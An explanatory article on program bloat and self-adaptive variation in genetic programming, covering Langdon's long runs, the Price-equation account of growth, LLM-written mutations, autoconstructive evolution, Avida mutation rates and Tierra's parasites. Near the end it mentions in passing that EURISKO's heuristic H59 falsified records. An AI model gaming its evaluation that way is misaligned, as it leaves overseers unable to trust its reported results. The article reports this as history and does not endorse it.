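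The buildup of useless code is called bloat, which *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) defines as growth "without (significant) return in terms of fitness". Some growth is necessary, since runs usually start from small random programs that may be too simple for the task. Bloated programs are slow and hard to read, and they may perform worse on new data.

### Programs as trees

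John Koza's 1992 book popularised the form of genetic programming in which programs are Lisp-like expressions that the computer treats as trees. In (+ (* x x) x), the addition is the root, and its two branches are the multiplication and the final x. Every function, variable and constant is a node, so this tree has five.

Each generation, the system runs every program and scores its output. It often chooses each parent by tournament, drawing several programs at random and taking the fittest. Subtree crossover then makes a child by replacing a random subtree of one parent with a copy of a random subtree from the other.

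Suppose the target is x² + x. These two programs compute it equally well:

```
(+ (* x x) x)

(+ (* x x)
   (+ x (* (- x x)
           (+ (* x 3) (/ x 7)))))
```

The second program has 17 nodes. Since x minus x is 0, the program multiplies its last line by 0, so the seven nodes there have no effect on the answer. Dead code like this is called an intron, a term borrowed from genetics.

### How large can the programs get?

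William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, has run genetic programming for far longer than usual. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), he used a standard test problem, the six-input multiplexer. Two of the six input bits act as an address, and the program must return whichever of the other four bits the address picks out. There are 64 possible inputs, so a perfect program scores 64. He evolved populations of 500 programs built from AND, OR, NAND and NOR, using crossover without mutation.

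In a typical run, the whole population first reached a perfect score in generation 312, but the programs kept growing. One perfect program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, and only 111 of them could affect its output. By generation 4,000, programs ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but the effective code of the entire population occupied only 721 positions in the tree.

Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, evolved programs to match the polynomial x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points, scoring them by their average error. The polynomial is the square of x³ − x, so a program of 15 nodes can compute it exactly. The evolved programs were vastly larger:

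| Problem | Population | Generations | Largest program in each run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer | 50 | 100,000 | 3.6 to 115 million nodes | Perfect in 2 of 10 runs |
| Polynomial | 4,000 | Under 10,000 | 13 to 15 million nodes | Close at all 48 points in 9 of 10 runs |
| Polynomial | 500 | 23,937 to 111,582 | 202 to 400 million nodes | Close at all 48 points in 3 of 6 runs |
| Polynomial | 48 | 143,251 to 1,000,000 | Up to 397 million nodes | Close at all 48 points in none of 11 runs |

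Many of these runs ended only because a program hit the size limit or the computer ran out of memory. Fitness often kept improving too. Each run with 4,000 programs improved on its best accuracy between 389 and 3,583 times, mostly by tiny amounts. So some of the added code helped, although a far smaller program could have done better.

The shape of the trees helps explain how fast they grow. Evolved trees resemble random ones, whose depth is about √(2π × size). A tree 100 levels deep therefore has about 1,600 nodes, and one 200 levels deep has about 6,400. If depth rises by a steady amount per generation, size rises roughly with the square of the number of generations. Langdon's *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* tested this up to generation 600 and found that growth reached the quadratic rate in continuous problems, where scores can take any value. In problems with few possible scores,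 growth slowed as the population converged. In Langdon and Banzhaf's runs with 4,000 programs, size grew in proportion to the number of generations raised to a power between 1.1 and 1.9.

### Growth depends on selection

Subtree crossover leaves the average size of programs unchanged, because it picks the subtrees it removes and the subtrees it inserts from the same population in the same way. Any steady growth must therefore come from selection.

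Experiments support the idea that selection for fitness causes programs to bloat. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), Walter Tackett found in 1994 that average growth was proportional to the strength of selection, and that programs did not bloat when selection ignored fitness. In *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), Langdon and Poli studied programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food. In a 1998 follow-up of the same name, which used mutation, they compared runs with and without selection for fitness and concluded that selection caused the growth.

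The mathematics is short. If crossover leaves the average size unchanged, the expected average in the next generation is simply the average size of the selected parents. Suppose selection picks each program with a probability proportional to its fitness. A program with fitness f in a population of N then has probability f / (N × mean fitness) of being the parent each time. Multiplying each program's size by its probability and adding up the results gives the mean of size × fitness, divided by mean fitness. Subtracting the current mean size leaves:

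```
expected growth = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness
```

Cov is the covariance of program size and fitness, which is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. It is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter. The equation is a form of Price's theorem from evolutionary biology.

If four programs have sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitnesses 1, 2, 2 and 3, their mean size is 25 and their mean fitness is 2. The mean of size × fitness is 57.5, so the covariance is 57.5 − 50 = 7.5. Dividing this by the mean fitness gives an expected growth of 7.5 / 2 = 3.75, which raises the mean size from 25 to 28.75.

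Tournaments give different selection probabilities, but the principle is the same. Poli and colleagues point out that any theory of bloat has to fit this equation, which means explaining why selection favours larger programs even when the extra code does nothing.

### Protection from crossover

The oldest explanation is that useless code protects working code. In the five-node program for x² + x, nearly every cut does damage. In the 17-node version, seven of the 17 possible cuts fall in the dead branch and are harmless. If the dead branch grew to 700 nodes, 99% of cuts would be harmless. The longer program scores no better, but more of its children work, and those children inherit the dead branch.

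Langdon's multiplexer runs provide a direct test. Most of the protection came from subtrees that give the same output for all 64 inputs, which Langdon called constants. A change beneath a constant can alter its output but seldom does. In the 500 generations after the population first converged, 99.6% of crossovers changed only code beneath a constant, and about 0.4% of these broke the child program, compared with about 40% of the remaining crossovers.

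Constants arise easily because logical functions lose information. A single input is 1 in half of the 64 cases, which gives it an entropy of 64 bits in Langdon's measure. The AND of two different inputs is 1 in only a quarter of the cases, which lowers the entropy to 51.9 bits. After many levels of such functions, a subtree may carry no information about its inputs.

### Removal bias

Terry Soule and James Foster suggested in 1998 that harmless cuts also tend to be small, because dead code usually sits low in the tree, where subtrees are small. Crossover can remove a small dead subtree without harm and put a larger one in its place.

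For example, when the 17-node program breeds with a copy of itself, a cut in the dead branch removes 2.4 nodes on average, while the inserted subtree averages 4.1 nodes, so the child gains about 1.6. A cut anywhere else removes 5.2 nodes on average, so the child loses about 1.1 and usually stops working. Across all 17 possible cuts, the gains and losses cancel exactly. But selection discards most of the broken children, which are smaller than their parents on average, so the survivors are larger on average.

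Langdon's data contain some evidence of removal bias. In a typical run, 6,695 children of two perfect parents had less than perfect scores. Of these, 3,428 were smaller than their first parent, which had supplied the root of the tree, and 2,018 were larger. But the first parent's size had a much stronger effect, as 90% of those first parents were smaller than average. Small programs had imperfect children mainly because they had less padding, which supports the protection theory over removal bias as the main cause in this run.

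### More long programs than short ones

Langdon and Poli offered a simpler explanation, which *The Evolution of Size and Shape* (Langdon, Soule and colleagues, 1999) also discussed. Once programs are large enough, the share that achieve a given score hardly changes with size, but the number of possible programs grows enormously. With the multiplexer's four functions and six inputs, there are 144 programs with one function, 6,912 with two and 414,720 with three. Most programs that achieve a given score are therefore long, and a search that moves among equally good programs will tend to find longer ones.

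This explanation does not depend on crossover, so it fits the growth of the ant programs under mutation. But programs grow only if the search can reach the longer ones. In one of Langdon and Banzhaf's runs, more than 90% of the programs had five nodes, and crossover kept reproducing this small solution for a million generations. In two other runs, similar small programs persisted for thousands of generations before crossover produced larger versions.

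### Crossover bias

Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli proposed in 2007 that crossover causes growth by changing the spread of program sizes, though it does not itself change the mean. Suppose every program in a population has the three-node form (+ x x). Crossover picks the root a third of the time and a leaf two-thirds of the time. Two-ninths of the children then have one node, five-ninths have three, and two-ninths have five, so the mean is still three. But a single node can solve hardly any interesting problems. If the one-node children have no offspring, the mean size of the remaining parents is 25/7, or about 3.6. Crossover makes more tiny programs in the next generation, selection removes those too, and the mean rises again.

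Crossover bias can't explain growth under mutation alone, so it is at most a partial explanation. It also predicts that the discarded programs should often be tiny, but in Langdon's converged populations they were mostly close in size to their first parents, which had thousands of nodes. Crossover bias probably matters more early in a run, when programs are small and a single cut can easily remove most of a program.

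The four explanations are compatible, so several may apply to the same run. Poli and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the field still had no single accepted theory of bloat. Langdon's measurements make protection the best-supported explanation for growth late in a run, at least for crossover on the multiplexer.

### Can bloat stop by itself?

When every program has the same fitness, the covariance is zero and the equation predicts no growth. Langdon found that program sizes wandered up and down in this case. But crossover occasionally broke a program, usually a smaller one, and selection removed it. Over thousands of generations, this was enough to keep the average size rising.

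A long run on the polynomial shows that programs can grow under very little selection. After the last improvement in one population of 500, an average of 0.38 programs per generation scored below the rest, and the mean size doubled over the remaining 2,819 generations. The equation makes this growth plausible. If the lower-scoring programs were two-thirds of the average size and had no offspring, the mean would rise by about 0.025% per generation, enough to double in about 2,700 generations.

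Langdon proposed a rough limit on program size, based on the chance that a crossover hits essential code, which is the size of that code divided by the size of the program. In a population of 500 with 497 essential nodes per program, crossover would hit essential code less than once per generation when programs exceeded 500 × 497, or about 250,000 nodes, leaving selection almost nothing to act on. For populations of 50, the limit was about 25,000 nodes. Over ten long runs, the median of the average program size was 42,507 nodes, which is the same order of magnitude as the estimate, although individual programs sometimes grew to thousands of times the predicted limit.

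The polynomial runs did not show the same natural end to growth. Their scores can differ by tiny amounts, so selection can still act on differences between programs that are almost equally good. Seven of the eleven runs with 48 programs stopped because they ran out of memory.

### Keeping programs small

The simplest remedy is a hard limit on size or depth, but Poli and colleagues describe a problem with a common way of enforcing it. If a child exceeds the limit, many systems put a copy of its parent into the next generation instead. Parents close to the limit have the most oversized children, so the system copies them unchanged more often, and the population fills with programs just under the limit. Giving oversized children a fitness of zero or repeating the crossover avoids this. The limit must also leave enough room for a solution, whose size the researcher may not know.

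Parsimony pressure subtracts a penalty, c × size, from each program's fitness. The growth equation shows how large c should be. To stop growth, the covariance between size and the penalised fitness must be zero:

```
Cov(size, fitness − c × size) = 0
Cov(size, fitness) − c × Var(size) = 0
c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)
```

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the four-program example, it is 125, so c is 7.5 / 125 = 0.06 per unit of size.

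| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Fitness after penalty | New chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.4 | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 25% | 0.8 | 40% |
| 30 | 2 | 25% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 40 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.6 | 30% |
| **Expected mean size** | | **28.75** | | **25** |

The penalty holds the mean at 25, but it shifts some offspring from the fittest program to a smaller one that performs worse. A stronger penalty can defeat the purpose of the search by selecting for shortness instead of the original aim. If c is above 0.1 in this example, the smallest and least fit program ranks first. Soule found in 1998 that excessive pressure could make populations converge on tiny, useless programs.

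Many systems keep c constant, although the right value varies between problems and during a run. Poli and McPhee recalculated it every generation. In tests on the multiplexer over 500 generations, they could hold average program size near 150 nodes, make it grow steadily or make it rise and fall in a wave. Their method controls average size but doesn't determine what size to aim for, and a target of 150 nodes doesn't help if the task needs 300.

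Poli's Tarpeian method, published in 2003, gives a fitness of zero to some randomly chosen programs of above-average size. The system doesn't have to run these programs, which also saves computing time. In the four-program example, giving each of the two larger programs a 40% chance of a zero would keep the expected mean at about 25.1. But the fittest program would have no offspring in two generations out of five. A large population is less harmed by such losses because other programs usually carry similar code.

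### When language models write the mutations

In newer systems, a language model replaces random crossover and mutation. It reads one or more programs with their scores and writes a new version. Random cuts no longer threaten the working code in the same way, so protective padding should be less useful, but programs have often grown anyway.

van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, tracked optimisation algorithms that language models wrote and revised. Code length tended to rise during the runs, especially with GPT-4o. More complex code went with better scores on two tasks, general optimisation and packing items into bins, but with worse scores on finding short routes between cities. At least some of the growth on the first two tasks may therefore have been useful.

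In *LLM-Meta-SR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a clearer case of bloat. They used a language model to evolve selection methods for genetic programming. When they didn't limit code length, the average program grew longer over the generations while the best score stagnated. To control this, they asked the model to write at most 30 lines. Because models don't always keep to such limits, they also selected programs for high scores and short code. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, in which the prompt can ask the model to increase or decrease a chosen feature of the code.

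The growth equation needs another term when a language model rewrites the programs. Random crossover leaves the average size unchanged, but a language model may add more code than it removes. If each rewrite added two lines on average, programs would grow by two lines per generation even when longer programs scored no better. A size penalty would then have to offset this growth as well as the growth caused by selection.

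Researchers can separate the two causes by running the model without selection. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) did this in *Mutation Without Variation*, using a small language for controlling a simulated agent and accepting every valid mutation for 300 steps. They counted distinct programs rather than measuring growth. In 87% of the 150 chains in their main experiment, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct program structures, compared with about 143 for random mutation with a limit on tree depth. These results suggest that unlimited growth was uncommon, because a model that keeps returning to the same few structures cannot keep making programs longer. However, the outcome depended heavily on the prompt and the model, and a language this small may offer less room for elaboration than Python.

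*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems that do use selection. On mathematical problems, the best program was typically a third longer at the end than at the start. On programming contest problems, which started with large programs, length hardly changed. This growth is small compared with Langdon's, but each run lasted only 100 steps.

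About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. A program can therefore stay the same length while the search spends much of its time removing code and putting it back. Some of the later work on the mathematical problems was also unnecessary. For 13 of 15 programs taken from the middle of a run, tuning only the numbers in the code matched or beat the run's final best score.

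### Is bloat a kind of goal drift?

No program in these experiments corrupted its evaluator. A multiplexer program with 15,000 useless instructions still gives the right answer for all 64 inputs, so its perfect score is accurate. Fitness can also keep rising while programs bloat, as it did for thousands of generations on the polynomial problem. On this view, bloat wastes memory and time but does not change the goal.

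Selection rewards different traits as a run goes on. At first, programs spread by solving more of the problem. Once nearly all of them have the same score, a program's success depends mostly on whether its children survive crossover intact. Researchers call a program's score, adjusted for this, its effective fitness. The fitness function doesn't measure the ability to survive crossover, and someone who wants a multiplexer has no use for it. Yet evolution can keep improving it for thousands of generations, filling nearly all of the available memory. A lineage might gain the same advantage more directly if it could also evolve its own methods of variation.

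Bloat fits the broad definition of goal drift, but it is a mild case when the population has already found a good solution, because the user can keep the best program, remove the dead code and stop the run. Langdon and Banzhaf deliberately let bloat continue to see how long evolution could keep improving the programs.

Bloat does more harm when the population has not solved the problem, because the padding that protects a program from damage also protects it from improvement. In one of the million-generation runs with 48 programs, the best program from generation 19 onwards returned about 0.077 whatever its input, even though programs grew to as many as 64 million nodes. Earlier programs had come close to the target at more of the 48 points, but they died out because their average error was worse. The proxy and the small population caused this part of the failure, and a size limit would not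 necessarily have prevented it.

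## What happens when the means of variation also evolve?

Padding protects evolved programs from crossover, which stays the same throughout an ordinary run of genetic programming. If crossover could change too, evolution might find a version that broke fewer programs and improved more of them. Several researchers have tried this, either by evolving the operators (the procedures that make new programs from old ones) or by letting each program build its own offspring. They wanted systems that would get better at improving as well as at the task, but selection usually depended only on task performance.

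### Schmidhuber's levels of programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system in his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. He argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. Improving the strategies is also a problem, so the same argument can be applied to it in turn.

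One version applies genetic programming to itself. Programs on the bottom level work on the task, programs on the next level modify them, and programs above those modify the modifiers. Schmidhuber wanted to avoid writing every level by hand by applying a few initial strategies to themselves, under evolutionary pressure, until better ones developed.

The thesis drew on EURISKO, Cyrano, neural networks and genetic algorithms. Schmidhuber also built a small self-referential language and put it under pressure to organise itself. He reported no concrete case of self-reference in the results and said the available computers were clearly too weak to make one likely.

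Schmidhuber (2017) called the thesis the first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI. EURISKO preceded it as an experiment and was rewriting its heuristics by 1981, although its edits to its own control code only caused bugs. In the same 2017 slides, Schmidhuber adds that a surrounding framework must let only "useful" self-modifications survive, a requirement that his success-story algorithm, developed after the thesis, tried to meet.

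### Operators that breed like programs

Edmonds (2001), in *Meta-Genetic Programming*, stored operators as trees, just like the programs they worked on. Each operator received two parent programs, with a randomly chosen node in each. Two simple operators look like this in Lisp-style notation:

```
(subs rand1 rand2)   ; graft a piece of parent 1 onto parent 2
rand1                ; copy parent 1
```

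The first works like subtree crossover. Larger trees can move to other nodes before cutting, or graft several times.

In the main experiment, 200 evolving operators bred a population of 600 programs. Ten fixed operators, nine for grafting and one for copying, bred the evolving operators. An operator's fitness was the average ratio of its children's fitness to their parents' fitness, so a score of 1.02 meant the children were on average 2% fitter than their parents.

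The first trials failed because the operators quickly destroyed the variety among the programs. To find out why, Edmonds applied 200 random operators to 10,000 random programs. Grafting operators like the one above preserved variety well but lowered fitness by about 2% on average, for a score of 0.98. Copying a program unchanged scores exactly 1, which is higher than the score of the standard operator in genetic programming. The standard operator is useful because it occasionally produces a child much better than its parents.

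Edmonds removed the parts of the operator language that destroyed the most variety. Copying operators then took over the operator population, because most of the others lowered fitness on average. The method worked only after Edmonds heavily discounted the score of any operator that left fitness unchanged.

The test problem was to detect whether an odd number of four inputs were 1, using only AND, OR and NOT. Edmonds ran each method 14 times. The best run with evolving operators found a perfect program in 36 generations, while the best ordinary run took 93. The totals were 28,800 and 55,800 evaluations, including evaluations of operators. The best runs are weak evidence about typical ones, and the two methods also failed in different ways. Runs with evolving operators improved quickly and then stopped, while ordinary runs kept improving ever more slowly.

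When Edmonds limited the depth of the programs, progress ended as soon as they reached the limit, and the operators converged on combinations that again amounted to copying. For example, grafting the whole of parent 1 onto the root of parent 2 replaces parent 2 completely, leaving a copy of parent 1.

Teller had earlier evolved recombination operators for programs represented as networks (*Evolving Programmers*, 1996). Networks have no obvious equivalent of swapping subtrees, so someone would otherwise have had to design an operator for each task. Edmonds considered Teller's techniques better proven than meta-genetic programming, but noted that they were hard to compare with ordinary genetic programming because networks had no standard operator.

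### Programs that build their own offspring

Lee Spector, a computer scientist at Hampshire College, eliminated the separate population of operators with autoconstructive evolution. Each program contains the code that makes its children, so a change to the program can also change how its descendants vary. Spector's programs are written in a language called Push, which, like Lisp, can handle code as data.

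The first system, Pushpop (2001), began with random programs and had no outside mutation. While a program worked on each test case, it also built a potential child, and tournaments decided whose children entered the next generation.

*Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) explains why every system of this kind has needed a rule against cloning. If a reasonably good program copies itself exactly, its identical descendants soon fill the population, and evolution ends because they can only produce more copies. Researchers could mutate the copies from outside, but the programs would then be under no pressure to evolve their own ways of varying.

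An example with invented numbers shows how fast programs that vary their children can die out. Suppose a population has 1,000 equally good programs. Half copy themselves exactly, and the other half produce varied children, 40% of which don't work. After ten generations, only six varying programs remain, and after 14 there will probably be none. By then they will have produced about 1,600 children. If one child in 100 is a major improvement, they will almost certainly produce one before they die out. If only one in 10,000 is, their chance of producing any is about 15%.

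Pushpop prohibited exact clones but allowed near-clones. It could solve only simple problems, such as finding the formula y = 5x² + x − 2 from examples. Its solutions were also hard to understand, because programs could use code from others in the population.

*Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* (Spector, 2010) lists the stricter rules of a later system, AutoPush. AutoPush blocked births in family lines that had not improved enough or that changed by the same amount every generation. Children also could not be identical to an ancestor or a potential sibling.

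AutoPush found formulas such as y = x³ − 2x² − x, and the method of variation changed over the ancestry of that solution. An early ancestor made each child by putting one random instruction in front of its own code. Six generations later, a descendant had two parts and put a random instruction in front of each, and a program in the next generation solved the problem.

The 2016 system, AutoDoG, tested every newborn program by making it produce temporary children. These had to differ from their parent and from one another, and they could not all differ from the parent by the same amount. If a newborn failed, a random program took its place, provided the replacement passed the same test.

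AutoDoG's main test problem was to write a program that prints a text with every space replaced by a line break and counts the other characters. AutoDoG solved it in 5–10% of runs. *Recent Developments in Autoconstructive Evolution* (Spector and Moscovici, 2017) reports that ordinary genetic programming in Push could reach about 95%. In one successful AutoDoG run, the winner's lineage began with a random program that had replaced a failed newborn in generation 91. The rule against poor reproducers therefore kept clones out and also supplied the winner's ancestor.

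### Mutation rates in Avida

An evolved operator is hard to evaluate because nobody knows what the best one would look like. A mutation rate, by contrast, is a single number, so researchers can find the best value by trial and compare it with the value that evolves.

*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) describes experiments with evolving mutation rates in Avida, where self-copying organisms run faster when they perform certain logic functions. Each run started with 3,600 identical organisms, each 100 instructions long, and lasted about 15,000 generations. The team first tried 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per organism per generation, with 50 runs of each. The best rate was about 4.64.

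They then let the rate evolve. Each organism inherited its parent's rate, with a 50% chance of a small random change. Fitness is an organism's expected growth rate relative to the original ancestor. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of fitness at the end of the runs, and the last column converts this to doublings because each rewarded function doubled an organism's speed.

| Mutation rate | Log of final fitness | Equivalent doublings |
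|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.64 | 14.45 | 48 |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 4.61 | 15 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 | 4 |

In populations that started at a rate of 10, the rate fell to the best value and then kept falling. In those that started at 0.001, the rate rose for a while but stayed at less than a hundredth of the best value.

Low mutation rates won because their benefits came sooner. At 4.64 mutations per organism, fewer than 1% of offspring are exact copies, and most mutations with any effect are harmful. Clune and colleagues had organisms with this rate compete against otherwise identical ones that never mutated. In all 50 contests, the non-mutating organisms drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations, although they could never improve again. Organisms with rates of 1 and 2.15 also won every contest against those with a rate of 4.64, within 800 generations.

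The outcome depended on the fitness landscape, an imaginary map on which similar genomes lie close together and height represents fitness. On a smooth landscape, some small change always increases fitness. A rugged landscape has valleys, which a population can cross only by first becoming less fit. To control the width of the valleys, the team built a much simpler world, in which genomes had ten sites and the favoured genome changed every 300 generations.

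With no fitness valley or a narrow one, the evolved mutation rates settled near the best fixed rate, and these populations did slightly better than populations held at that rate. With wider valleys, the evolved rates ended orders of magnitude too low. The best fixed rate rose as the valleys widened, so evolution was moving the rate in the wrong direction.

Further contests showed that the wait for a useful mutation affected which mutation rate won. In a world with a wide valley, the best rate was 0.24, and the team ran it against a rate of 0.06 in 250 contests. When all the organisms started on the same side of the valley, the higher rate took over in 149 contests and the lower rate in 24, with the rest undecided after 300 generations. When one organism with the higher rate started on the far side, its rate took over in 242 contests and the lower rate in none. A fall in the mutation rate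 also delays the next valley crossing, which gives still lower rates more time to spread.

Making the mutation rate itself harder to change did not help. A 10,000-fold difference in how often the rate changed affected how quickly it fell but not where it settled.

### Steps that shrink too quickly

Even without competition between high and low mutation rates, a search can lose its ability to explore. Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, studied a method that keeps one solution, tries random steps away from it, and accepts only steps that improve it. The steps grow after a success and shrink after a failure, much as in Ingo Rechenberg's one-fifth rule, which enlarges the steps when more than a fifth of recent ones have succeeded.

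Suppose the search reaches a local optimum, a solution better than everything near it, while a better region lies some distance away. Every failure shrinks the steps and so lowers the chance that the next one will reach that region. If the chance starts at 10% and halves after each failure, the total chance of getting there is about 19%, even with unlimited attempts. If it stayed at 10%, the chance of getting there within 50 attempts would be more than 99%.

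Rudolph proved that the chances of escape shrink fast enough that the search can stay stuck forever. This holds for the usual bell-shaped distribution of steps and for any other whose components are independent and most likely to be small. The proof covers rules of this type, not every form of self-adaptation, though Rudolph saw no obvious reason why methods that sometimes accept worse solutions should do better.

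Shrinking the steps more slowly guarantees an escape but makes the search very slow. Rudolph preferred to keep the usual rule, which finds nearby optima quickly, and add occasional steps from a fixed distribution that the rule could not change.

### Making variation pay at once

A system's ability to keep improving is a separate goal from its present performance. The fitness scores in Avida were accurate, and evolution favoured organisms that reproduced faster at the time. But for a researcher who wanted the population to keep improving, immediate fitness was a poor proxy, and selecting for it made the population worse at evolving.

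Self-adaptation can work when useful changes come quickly enough to outweigh the harmful ones, as they did on smooth landscapes. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes another case, in which Earl and Deem's simulated proteins evolved larger mutations when their environment changed faster or more drastically. In *Self-adaptation of Genetic Operators Through Genetic Programming Techniques*, Cruz-Salinas and Gomez Perdomo (2017) evolved operators as trees alongside the solutions and reported better results on standard test functions.

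After each program built a child, Spector and Moscovici's system deleted some of the child's genes at random, at a default rate of 0.1. A family line that only copied itself would therefore decay, so it had to add new code to maintain its performance. Spector and Moscovici also favoured younger family lines and gave programs better tools for editing genomes.

With all three changes, 75% of 20 runs solved the line-break problem within 300 generations, and the rest solved it by generation 628. With the deletions and the new tools, autoconstruction also solved a problem that involved finding the differences between two strings, which ordinary genetic programming had not solved despite many attempts. The first program to solve it added genes to its children at a rate of about 0.092, close to the rate at which the system deleted them.

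These rules are proxies too. Random deletion rewards programs that replace lost code, whether or not the new code is likely to be useful. Spector and colleagues wanted AutoDoG's test to find programs whose descendants would differ in how they varied their own offspring, but acknowledged that a program could pass without having such descendants.

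## What did programs evolve towards when no goal was set?

Spector's programs built their own offspring, but a fitness score still determined which programs could breed. Other researchers used no score. They put self-copying numbers or programs into a computer's memory and watched what spread.

### Barricelli's numbers and Core War

*Digital Genesis*, by Taylor, Dorin and Korb, credits Nils Barricelli with the first substantial experiments in computer evolution, which he ran at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton between 1953 and 1956. Barricelli, a mathematical biologist, wanted to know whether partnerships between simple self-copying things could have helped life begin. Dyson writes in *Barricelli's Universe* that the first run, on the night of 3 March 1953, started from random numbers drawn from a shuffled pack of cards.

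*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and repeats some of the experiments. The world was a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number. In each generation, a number moved as many cells as its own value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. If the cell where it landed had just held another number, a second copy of the moving number appeared, shifted from the starting cell by that other number's value. For example, if cell 10 holds a 3 and cell 13 holds a 1, the 3 moves to cell 13 and another 3 appears in cell 11. Without the 1, the 3 would move but not multiply. When two numbers landed on the same cell, a collision rule might add them together or delete both, which served as mutation.

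In Barricelli's experiments, groups of numbers formed that copied themselves as a unit. Parasites also appeared, which could multiply only beside a host group. The simulated world stopped producing anything new if one collision rule applied everywhere, but it kept changing for longer if different places had different rules. Barricelli made some groups play a board game, TacTix, for the right to copy themselves into a disputed spot. Their numbers encoded their moves, and their play improved over the generations.

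In Core War, a programming game from the 1980s, real programs competed in the same kind of contest. The programs, called warriors, share one block of memory and are written to destroy each other by overwriting code. The simplest warrior is a single instruction, "MOV 0, 1", which copies itself into the next cell. The computer then runs the copy, which does the same, so the warrior moves through memory.

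In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray argued that Core War programs could copy themselves but were unlikely to evolve. Their language has about ten basic instructions, but most include numbers. Counting every combination gives roughly 100 billion different instructions, so a random change seldom produces a useful one. The programs also destroy one another on contact. Ray designed Tierra to avoid both problems.

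### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer with 32 instructions, none of which includes a numeric operand. Ray chose a simulated machine partly because programs evolved in the machine code of real computers might become viruses that nobody could eradicate.

Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, so a jump can't specify an address. It uses a template instead, a short pattern of two do-nothing instructions, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0001 makes the system search outwards in both directions for the nearest opposite pattern, 1110, and continue from there. Ray borrowed the idea from molecules, which bind to each other by matching shapes. A program can therefore move around in memory, or grow in the middle, without breaking its jumps.

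The organisms live in an area of memory that Ray called the soup, which usually holds about 60,000 instructions. Each organism owns the block it occupies and can claim a second block for its offspring. Other organisms can't write in these blocks, but they can read and run the code in them.

The system's slicer gives each organism a short turn on the processor, and its reaper starts killing organisms from the top of a queue when the soup is about 80% full. Newborns join at the bottom. An organism moves up when it makes an error and down when it carries out certain difficult instructions correctly, so faulty programs tend to die young. Old age also raises the risk of death.

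Variation in Tierra comes from three kinds of error. The system flips a random bit somewhere in the soup about once per 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that organisms copy, so 3% to 8% of copies of an 80-instruction program contain a copying error. Instructions also occasionally give slightly wrong results, such as adding two instead of one.

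Ray started each run with one 80-instruction organism, the ancestor, which he had written to debug the simulator. It does nothing except copy itself:

```
1111   START
       find START and END, and subtract to get own size
1101   REPRODUCE
       claim a block of that size
       call COPY
       divide, then return to REPRODUCE
1100   COPY
       copy one instruction at a time until none are left
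       return to whoever called
1110   END
```

The ancestor takes 839 instructions to make its first copy. After about 400,000 instructions, some 375 ancestors and their unfinished offspring fill the soup enough to trigger the reaper.

### How a program without copying code reproduces

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray traced one possible origin to a single flipped bit, which changes the COPY marker from 1100 to 1110, the pattern for END.

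1. The mutant looks for its own END and finds the altered marker first. It calculates its size as 45 instead of 80.
2. It claims a block of 45 instructions and copies only that much of itself. The offspring has the code for measuring itself and for reproducing, but no COPY code.
3. The offspring measures itself correctly as 45 instructions long and claims a block for its own offspring.
4. It calls COPY. The system finds no 1100 in the offspring's code, so it searches nearby memory, usually up to 200–400 instructions away, and finds the marker in an ancestor.
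5. The offspring's processor runs the ancestor's COPY code. That code copies whatever the processor's registers point to, and they still hold the offspring's own location and size.
6. COPY finishes and returns to the caller. The 45-instruction program divides and starts again.

The parasite uses its own processor time, so it doesn't directly take anything from the host. But its 45 instructions are quicker to copy than the host's 80, and both compete for the same memory. Unlike H59 in EURISKO, the parasite doesn't falsify any records. It only needs permission to run a neighbour's code, which Tierra gives every program.

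Parasites can't replace their hosts completely. When hosts become rare, most parasites have no COPY code within reach, so their calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and they die. The hosts then recover. Ray found that ancestors and 45-instruction parasites rose and fell together in cycles, much like predators and prey.

### From parasites to cheats

Over about a billion instructions, or 17 hours on Ray's larger machines, a series of other types evolved. These runs favoured small organisms.

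| Length | Type | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Uses its own COPY code |
| 45 | Parasite | Runs a neighbour's COPY code |
| 79 | Resistant host | Copies itself, and 45-instruction parasites die out around it |
| 51 | New parasite | Survives alongside the resistant host |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Copies itself, and also takes over the processors of parasites |
| 61 | Cooperator | Needs a similar organism next to it |
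| 27 | Cheat | Sits between cooperators and intercepts their jumps |

The hyper-parasite differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions, and two changes mattered most. Its COPY code jumped to its own REPRODUCE code instead of returning to the caller. After each copy, it measured itself again and put its location and size in the registers. When a parasite ran this code, the parasite's processor never returned to the parasite's own code and from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.

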